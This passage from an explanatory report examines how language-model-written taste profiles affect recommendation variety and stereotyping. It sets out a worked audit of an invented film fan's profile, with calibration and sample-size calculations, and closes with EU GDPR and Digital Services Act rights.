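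A high α is not unreasonable in itself. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 80% of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations. But Netflix viewers choose from a page with many rows of titles, so what they pick and what they pass over are evidence of their taste. In the simulation, acceptance is automatic and so carries no information. A more realistic version would show people more items than they consume and let them choose according to tastes hidden from the system.

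### Famous names and obscure ones

Language models are trained on more text about well-known artists, which could explain why recommenders that use these models favour popular items. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a model family whose training text is public, so researchers could count how often each name occurs in it. The models' judgements of which of two things is more popular followed these counts more closely than Wikipedia popularity, especially in larger models. This would also fit Jee and Shaw's finding that models prefer critics' favourites to commercial hits, if people write more about critics' favourites than the size of their audiences would suggest.

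*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) also finds a bias towards popular items and warns that it can reinforce itself, since recommended items gather more data and the others gather less.

The bias does not seem to come from the written profile. Gagliano and colleagues, whose text-based rankings worked better for fans of popular artists, also gave the language model a plain list of a listener's artists with no profile. The model scored 0.75, against 0.82 for matrix factorisation. Replacing the list with a basic written profile made no substantial difference, and profiles from more elaborate prompts scored between 0.74 and 0.77. The model was therefore already less accurate when it read only names, and a written profile did not substantially change that. The test measured only how well the model picked out artists the person already liked from a mix that included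 an equal number of other people's artists, so it does not show whether obscure artists would get less exposure in a real service.

### Live tests of written interests

Google's live test comes closest to an experiment on whether written profiles narrow what real people watch. For more than 30 days, Wang and colleagues compared viewers whose recommendations drew on model-written interests with viewers who had only the existing recommender. In the first group, the number of topics people engaged with was 0.04% higher, and the number of people with several lasting topics was 0.03% higher. Both differences are tiny, but they point towards more variety.

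The system's design probably explains this. The prompt also asked the language model to suggest three new, related topics for every interest it found. For each request, the service picked one existing interest and one of these "exploration" interests at random, so that it would not keep serving the highest-scoring topic and neglect older ones. A profile for the invented film fan, for example, might list heist films and suggest films about art forgery.

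Videos found through exploration interests received 41% fewer impressions than those found through existing interests, because the ranker tended to pass over them. People who did see them were 13.6% more likely to watch. Wang and colleagues conclude that the existing recommender misses topics people would enjoy. That may be right, but the watch rate would also be higher if the ranker rejected most unfamiliar videos and let through only the most promising. Either way, the ranker limited new topics here more than the written profile did.

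At Meta, Guo and colleagues found that promoting every video that matches a declared interest concentrates the feed on one topic. Their system therefore counts how much matching content a person has recently seen for each interest, including videos that the ordinary recommender supplied. It promotes an interest less as the count rises, and the interest becomes eligible for promotion again as the count falls.

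In a six-day randomised test, updating this count in real time and adjusting the limits reduced the company's measure of days on which one interest floods the feed by 15.4%. The test compared the new version with an older one that updated its counts daily, so it does not show how much flooding the written interests cause compared with having none. In a separate test, the system gave priority to refreshing interests with little recent exposure, and the share of interests that received a video the person watched for at least three seconds rose by 8.3%.

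People can also break the feedback loop by adding missing interests to a written profile, but few may do so. In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 1,775 active users of the film site MovieLens an editable summary of their tastes for eight weeks, and only 216 (12%) edited it. The site's recommender did not use the summary, so people had less reason to edit it than they would on a service that did. Even so, these were keen film raters, and a streaming service should not count on its customers to correct a profile that has become too narrow.

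### Better ranking without written profiles

A recent Netflix study shows how much variety can change without written profiles. Aridor and colleagues studied 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. Some kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others received every improvement Netflix made in that period. The improvements included new ways of training the ranker and new inputs, but the researchers do not list written profiles among them.

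The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration as the sum of the squared shares of all titles. If ten titles each get 10% of plays, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one gets 55% and the other nine get 5% each, it is 0.33. With the improved recommender, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Recommendations and plays both shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, while the least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles each.

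Aridor and colleagues suggest that a recommender shows people hits when it can't predict well what they want. Hits already reach the people who like them, and there is too little data on obscure titles, so a better system mostly helps the titles in between. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model of two million Netflix users. It predicted that replacing Netflix's recommender with a popularity ranking would cut viewing by 12%, and with matrix factorisation by 4%, both with large losses of diversity. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16% and hardly make it more diverse. Nearly everyone involved in the two studies worked for Netflix, but the pattern matches the one at Spotify, where the personal row also spread listening over more podcasts.

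Neither Netflix result rules out narrowing for individuals. A subscriber who watches three heist films instead of two has played more distinct titles without any gain in variety. Spotify found less variety per person when it counted categories, and Netflix found more when it counted titles, so the two findings could both be true of the same service.

A written profile can narrow what a person sees in ways that an ordinary ranker cannot. A short summary leaves things out, as it did for Deezer's reggae listener, and if a service recommends only from the profile, the person won't see what it omits. Meta and Google reduce this problem by adding the written interests to an existing recommender instead of replacing it. A profile can also include a guess about the person's group, as LLMRec's did with gender, although no study has yet shown how much that guess alone narrows a person's recommendations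 over time.

A study has to keep the ranker fixed and change only the profile to separate their effects. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026), which appears to be another version of the study by Sabouri and colleagues, uses this design. Its measures include how much the titles in each person's list differ from one another and how much of the catalogue is recommended to at least one person. But it scores the lists against past viewing, so nobody saw them and no feedback loop between recommendations and viewing could form. A live version would randomly assign people to the same ranker with no profile, with a profile, or with a profile plus exploration interests. After several months, it would compare the variety of genres each person watched and how much people's viewing differed.

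## How to audit a film taste profile, step by step

To audit a written taste profile, someone compares the text with what the person has watched and with what the service then recommends. Suppose that a language model has written this profile for Maria, the invented film fan:

*A woman in her thirties who likes heist films and slow science fiction. Prefers night scenes lit by neon. Favourite directors: Michael Mann and Wong Kar-wai. Enjoys romantic comedies and avoids war films.*

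Maria has finished 20 films on the service:

| Genre | Films |
|---|---|
| Crime (10) | *Heat*, *Thief*, *Collateral*, *Miami Vice*, *Rififi*, *Le Cercle Rouge*, *Ocean's Eleven*, *Inside Man*, *Widows*, *Drive* |
| Science fiction (5) | *Solaris*, *Stalker*, *Arrival*, *Moon*, *Blade Runner* |
| Romantic drama (4) | *Chungking Express*, *In the Mood for Love*, *Happy Together*, *Days of Being Wild* |
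| Documentary (1) | *Man on Wire* |

She also started *Notting Hill* and stopped after ten minutes. All the audit results below are invented too.

### Trace every statement to the films behind it

The auditor splits the profile into single statements and lists the films that support each one.

| Statement | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in her thirties | None | Flag |
| Likes heist films | Seven films, including *Rififi* and *Widows* | Keep |
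| Likes slow science fiction | *Solaris*, *Stalker*, *Arrival*, *Moon* | Keep |
| Prefers neon-lit night scenes | *Thief*, *Drive*, *Blade Runner*, *Chungking Express* | Keep |
| Favourite director Michael Mann | Four films | Keep |
| Favourite director Wong Kar-wai | Four films | Keep |
| Enjoys romantic comedies | None finished, one abandoned | Flag |
| Avoids war films | None | Flag |

Three of the eight statements have no support. The line about romantic comedies clearly fails, because the only evidence contradicts it. The model probably inferred it from her gender, which it must have inferred from her name. The auditor should delete both lines.

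"Avoids war films" is harder to judge. Maria has not watched any, but the service may never have shown her one. A log of the titles on her screen would help, since passing over 30 war films would be evidence that she avoids them. Without the log, the auditor should ask her.

The auditor should also check whether each film fits at least one statement in the profile. Here, 19 of the 20 films do. The exception is *Man on Wire*, so the profile leaves out a possible interest in documentaries.

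Tracing a statement shows only that the model did not make it up, so a statement that passes can still be wrong about Maria's taste. She may have watched the Tarkovsky films for a course, or chosen *Ocean's Eleven* because it filled her home screen for a week.

### Ask Maria to find her own profile

Maria then rates six profiles from 1 to 7, her own and five decoys, as in Deezer's test. The auditor first removes every mention of age and gender from all six. Otherwise she could reject a decoy just because it describes a man of sixty. Four of the decoys should be the profiles of other people of her age, gender and country, and the fifth should be written from the films that women in their thirties watch most on the service. If she rates the fifth as highly as her own, her profile may describe little more than her group.

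She rates her own profile 5 and the decoys 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Her score is 5 minus the decoys' median of 3, which is 2. This is a weak pass, because someone rating six texts at random would put their own alone at the top up to one time in six. A company should therefore test more people. If 20 people each rate six texts, seven or more would put their own first by chance only 3.7% of the time, so seven is a reasonable minimum for a pass.

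A profile that scores zero or less fails, and the best way to fix it is to ask the person which lines are wrong. This is also worth doing after a pass, because a profile can score well overall and still contain a wrong line. Maria crosses out the romantic comedies, says she has nothing against war films, and adds that she loved *Man on Wire* and would like more documentaries. Her answers settle two questions that her viewing history could not.

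Even a high score does not show that the recommendations will be good, since Deezer found only a weak link between the two.

### Change the identity cue and leave the rest alone

The next test shows whether the phrase "a woman in her thirties" changes what the service recommends. The auditor first has to delete the line about romantic comedies, since it would bring such films into every version of the profile. The auditor also decides in advance to count romantic comedies, because searching the results for whichever genre changed most would almost always find a difference.

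The auditor sends each version of the profile to the recommender ten times, requesting 20 films each time, and calculates each list's Drift from a list made without the cue.

| Version of the profile | Average Drift | Romantic comedies per list |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, run again unchanged | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| No cue, reworded | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| No cue, with "The account was opened in March" added | 0.45 | 0.2 |
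| "A woman in her thirties" | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| "A man in his thirties" | 0.51 | 0.1 |

The recommender fails the audit, and the last column shows this much more clearly than Drift does. Rewording the profile changes the list almost as much as adding the cue does, but only the word "woman" brings in romantic comedies. A company that knows what each group watches could instead calculate SliceShift, which measures movement towards a group's favourites across all films, not just in one genre.

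To check whether a different list is worse, the auditor could also hold back the films that Maria watched most recently and count how many appear in each list. This test needs many people, because one person has only a few held-back films, and the counts will rarely differ by more than one or two between lists.

The service can fix the problem by deleting the cue from the profile. If romantic comedies still appear, the model may be reacting to the user's first name or another hint, and the service can rerank the list to push down films chosen for their popularity with the user's demographic group. A passing result applies only to the wording the auditor tried, so names and hobbies need their own tests. The service should repeat all the tests whenever it changes the model.

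### How many people and how many runs

Ten runs are enough for the count of romantic comedies but not for Drift. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

runs = 2 × 7.84 × (variation between runs)² / (difference to detect)²

The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the test a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If the number of romantic comedies has a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs, detecting a difference of two films takes 2 × 7.84 × 1.44 / 4 = 5.6, or six runs. If Drift has a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting the gap of 0.06 between the cue and the reworded profile takes about 175 runs.

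These runs concern Maria alone. To learn whether the cue changes lists for users in general, a company needs many people, and the formula becomes

people = 7.84 × (*B*² + 2*W*²/*r*) / δ²

Here *B* is how much the true effect differs from person to person, *W* is the variation between runs for one person, *r* is the number of runs per version and δ is the effect to detect. For films, a realistic δ is 0.07, about what Gan and Dong found that a cue added to Drift beyond paraphrasing. For music it was 0.036. With *B* = 0.1 and *W* = 0.2, which a small pilot should replace with real values, the numbers are:

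| Runs per version | People needed for films | People needed for music |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 545 |
| 5 | 42 | 158 |
| 10 | 29 | 109 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 61 |

Repeated runs help a lot at first, but they cannot remove the differences between people. An outside researcher who struggles to find volunteers should do five or ten runs per person. A company with millions of users can do one run for each of several hundred people, which needs fewer lists overall. Gan and Dong's samples of up to 600 people were therefore large enough even for music.

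Testing more cues increases the risk of a false alarm. With eight independent cues and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A stricter threshold for each cue solves this but needs about 63% more people. Detecting rare failures takes even larger samples. If an auditor reads 300 profiles and finds no unsupported statement about identity, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

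### Compare the mix of films with the history

A list can contain only films that Maria would enjoy and still misrepresent her taste, for example if all 20 are crime films. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) calls a list calibrated when it reflects a person's interests in roughly the same proportions as their history. Someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about 70% romances.

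Recommenders often miss this target even without stereotyping, because they are optimized for accuracy. With only those two percentages to go on, the most accurate strategy is to recommend only romances, which is right 70% of the time. Recommending the genres in proportion is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Steck found the same effect in real film ratings. Among the tenth of users whose lists were furthest from their histories, documentaries made up about 3% of viewing but almost disappeared from the top 50 recommendations.

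Steck's measure compares *p*(*g*), the share of genre *g* in the history, with *q*(*g*), its share in the recommendations:

C = Σ *p*(*g*) × ln(*p*(*g*) / *q̃*(*g*)), where *q̃*(*g*) = 0.99 *q*(*g*) + 0.01 *p*(*g*)

The small adjustment to *q* prevents division by zero when a genre is missing from the list. A score of 0 means the proportions match exactly. The formula can also give more weight to recent films or higher positions, but here every film counts equally.

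These are typical lists of 20 films for Maria, before and after two repairs:

| Genre | History | Original profile | After deleting the flagged lines | After adding a documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 50% | 45% | 60% | 55% |
| Science fiction | 25% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Romantic drama | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Documentary | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Romantic comedy | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
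| C | | 0.465 | 0.195 | 0.008 |

For the original profile, crime contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4505) = 0.052 to the score, science fiction 0.126, romantic drama 0.057 and documentary 0.230, for a total of 0.465.

The missing documentary accounts for half of the total because the measure is very sensitive to small interests. Steck intended this, so that minor tastes don't disappear. But if a system picked 20 films at random in exactly Maria's proportions, it would include no documentary 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). One list without a documentary could therefore easily be due to chance, but ten would be hard to explain that way. Maria has also said she wants more documentaries, which is a better reason to act than the score.

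The score doesn't show which films replaced the missing ones, so the auditor has to read the table as well as the total. Romantic comedies add nothing to the score directly because their share of the history is zero, and five westerns in their place would give the same 0.465.

To interpret a score, you also need to know its range. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, warns that researchers often use fairness measures without knowing their range or the cases where they can't be computed. The worst possible score on this measure is ln(100) = 4.6, when the list contains none of the person's genres. Steck's ordinary recommender averaged 0.677 for lists of ten films and 0.185 for lists of 50. Maria's 0.465 for 20 films is therefore not unusual, although a quarter of her list came from a stereotype. Short lists score worse partly because they can't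 match small shares, such as 5% documentaries in a list of ten.

Reranking repairs a poor mix when suitable films are among the candidates but too far down. Steck's method builds the list one film at a time, and at each place it picks the film that gives the highest value of

(1 − λ) × (sum of the predicted scores) − λ × C

Suppose one place is left, and the candidates are a crime film with a predicted score of 0.9 and a documentary with 0.6. The crime film leaves C at 0.195, while the documentary lowers it to 0.008. Counting only the last film's predicted score, the crime film comes out ahead at λ = 0.5, by 0.35 to 0.30, and the documentary at λ = 0.8, by 0.11 to 0.02. The two tie at about λ = 0.62.

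Calibration reduces accuracy somewhat. In Steck's tests with lists of ten, λ = 0.5 cut the average C from 0.677 to 0.274 and lowered recall only from 0.209 to 0.199, but λ = 0.99 lowered recall to 0.090. Longer lists can be calibrated with less loss of accuracy. With 50 films, λ = 0.9 cut C from 0.185 to 0.061 and recall barely changed. Steck suggests keeping λ small at the top of the list and raising it further down.

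*Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that any label can replace genre, so the same formula works for directors. In Maria's history, 20% of the films are by Mann, 20% by Wong and 60% by others. If the repaired list has six films by Mann, four by Wong and ten by others, C is only 0.028. But this list might include only seven directors, while her history includes 13. Grouping the other directors together hides this loss of variety, so the auditor should also count directors.

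### Make one positive and one negative request

To test a positive request, the auditor adds Maria's wish for "more documentaries" to the repaired profile, runs it again, and counts the documentaries. An increase from one to four, with the rest of the list largely intact, would be a pass. If the list hardly changes, the service may be using the profile too little for an edit to matter. In that case, rewording the request won't help, but reserving one or two places in the list for documentaries will.

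To test a negative request, the auditor adds "no romantic comedies", and the average number of romantic comedies per list rises from 0.2 to 1.4. Spotify had the same failure with "no electronic music". The rise of 1.2 films is small compared with the variation between runs, so the auditor needs 16 runs per version to confirm it.

The repair is to filter films by label. The auditor should then check what else the filter removes. If the catalogue files *Chungking Express* under both romance and comedy, a crude rule could remove films like the ones Maria loves.

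If a service passes both requests, steering works today. Some services periodically rewrite the profile, so the auditor should repeat the requests after the next rewrite to see whether the service still passes.

### Repeat the audit after several rounds of use

Suppose that Maria watches ten more recommended films, nine of them crime and one science fiction. Crime now makes up 19 of her 30 films, or 63%. The service's next list has 13 crime films, three science fiction films, three romantic dramas and one documentary. The auditor can compare it with her updated history or with the original 20 films:

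| Compared with | C |
|---|---|
| Her updated history | 0.012 |
| Her original 20 films | 0.053 |

Against the updated history, the list looks almost as well calibrated as before (0.008). Against the original history, the score is more than six times as high. The scores differ because the updated history includes the recommendations being judged. An auditor should therefore save the history, the profile and the lists at the start, and compare every later list with both the original and the updated history.

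A higher score against the old history does not prove that the service narrowed Maria's taste, since she may have been in the mood for crime films. Films she found by searching are better evidence, because the recommender did not suggest them. For a stronger test, a company can keep a random group of users on the original recommender. It should measure variety both for each person and across people, because one rose while the other fell in Spotify's podcast test.

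Steck warns that even a perfectly calibrated list can keep someone inside their past interests. The proposed remedy replaces the target with a mixture:

new target = β × *p*₀(*g*) + (1 − β) × *p*(*g*)

Here *p*₀ gives some weight to every genre. If the catalogue has ten genres with equal weight and β is 0.2, the six genres Maria has never watched get 2% each, or 12% together, which is about two places in a list of 20. Steck also suggests using the average of all users for *p*₀. A service that used the average for women in their thirties would bring the stereotype back.

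### Who can run each step

| Step | Maria | The company | An outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace statements | Yes, with copies of the profile and history | Yes, for a large sample of users | With volunteers' copies |
| Rate decoys | Only by swapping profiles with other people | Yes | Yes, with volunteers |
| Change the identity cue | Only on a public chatbot | Yes, on the real system | On public models, or with test accounts |
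| Compare the mix | Yes, by hand | Yes | With volunteers' lists |
| Make requests | Yes, if the service accepts them | Yes | With test accounts |
| Repeat later | Yes, by saving copies | Yes, with a control group | With volunteers over several months |

Only the company can change one line in a profile and run its own recommender on the result. A researcher who pastes Maria's profile into a public chatbot learns how that chatbot responds, which may be very different from how the streaming service's recommender responds.

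### Rights under EU data protection law

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, Maria can ask the service for a copy of her personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so a taste profile attached to her account should count, including the lines a model inferred. She should ask for the profile, her viewing history and the log of titles the service showed her. The company normally has a month to reply, and must do so free of charge unless it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

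Other articles let her have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, have data erased or object to profiling. She could easily dispute "a woman in her thirties" if she is 52. A company could argue that "enjoys romantic comedies" is a prediction rather than a fact, but it would have little reason to refuse to remove it.

She probably can't force the company to explain its ranking. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a list of films is unlikely to have. Uber and Ola drivers had a stronger case because the decisions affected their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose personal data and information about certain automated systems, as Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

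The company already has the right to test its own system, but it has to handle the data lawfully. Companies may generally process special categories of data, which include race, religion and sexual orientation but not age or gender, only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. So a service could compare results by gender fairly easily but would need volunteers to compare them by race.

### What the Digital Services Act covers

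The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, which are services that publish their users' material. Platforms other than small firms must explain in their terms the main criteria their recommenders use and any settings that change those criteria. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a recommendation option that does not use profiling and pay for a yearly independent audit. Users can run a rough version of the history test by comparing the feed with and without profiling.

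These rules mostly do not cover a film service that streams a catalogue it licenses or produces. In 2025 the designated very large services included YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok, but not Netflix, Spotify or Deezer. The strongest duties can therefore apply to Meta's written interests, but not to the profile in this example.

Researchers face the same limit, because Article 40 requires only designated platforms and search engines to share data for research on systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* To get public data, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need (European Commission, 2025). To get data that is not public, they must apply through an online portal, described in Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked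 Questions* (2025), and be approved by a national regulator. A study of stereotyped profiles might qualify as research on discrimination, but a complaint about one person's film recommendations would not.

The route for requesting non-public data opened in October 2025 and has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An EU official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained data.

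### Amendments still under negotiation

Researchers studying a film service without its help will usually have to ask volunteers to request their own data and share it. By the estimate above, 42 people with five runs each would be enough for one cue. A proposed change to the GDPR could make it harder to collect data this way.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, compares the old and new wording in *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026). Under the proposal, a company could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right for "purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive, whereas today it has to demonstrate that it is. EDRi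 objects that people should not have to justify a request.

Maria's request would probably still be safe, since checking what a company has inferred about her is plainly a data protection purpose. A company could more easily challenge identical requests that forty-two people send for a researcher's study. Turki describes the same worry about workers who request data as evidence for a dispute with their employer.

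The Commission also proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person. A firm that received taste profiles without names might then fall outside the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected this in its October 2026 position and kept the current definition. It supported changes to how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

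None of this is law yet. Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, and that the responsible commissioner hoped it would have one in the first quarter of 2027. A parliamentary adviser expected it to take longer. The companion package on AI became law in July 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes its main effect as delaying duties under the EU's AI Act. A service that received Maria's request in early December 2026 would still have to answer it under the existing rules.
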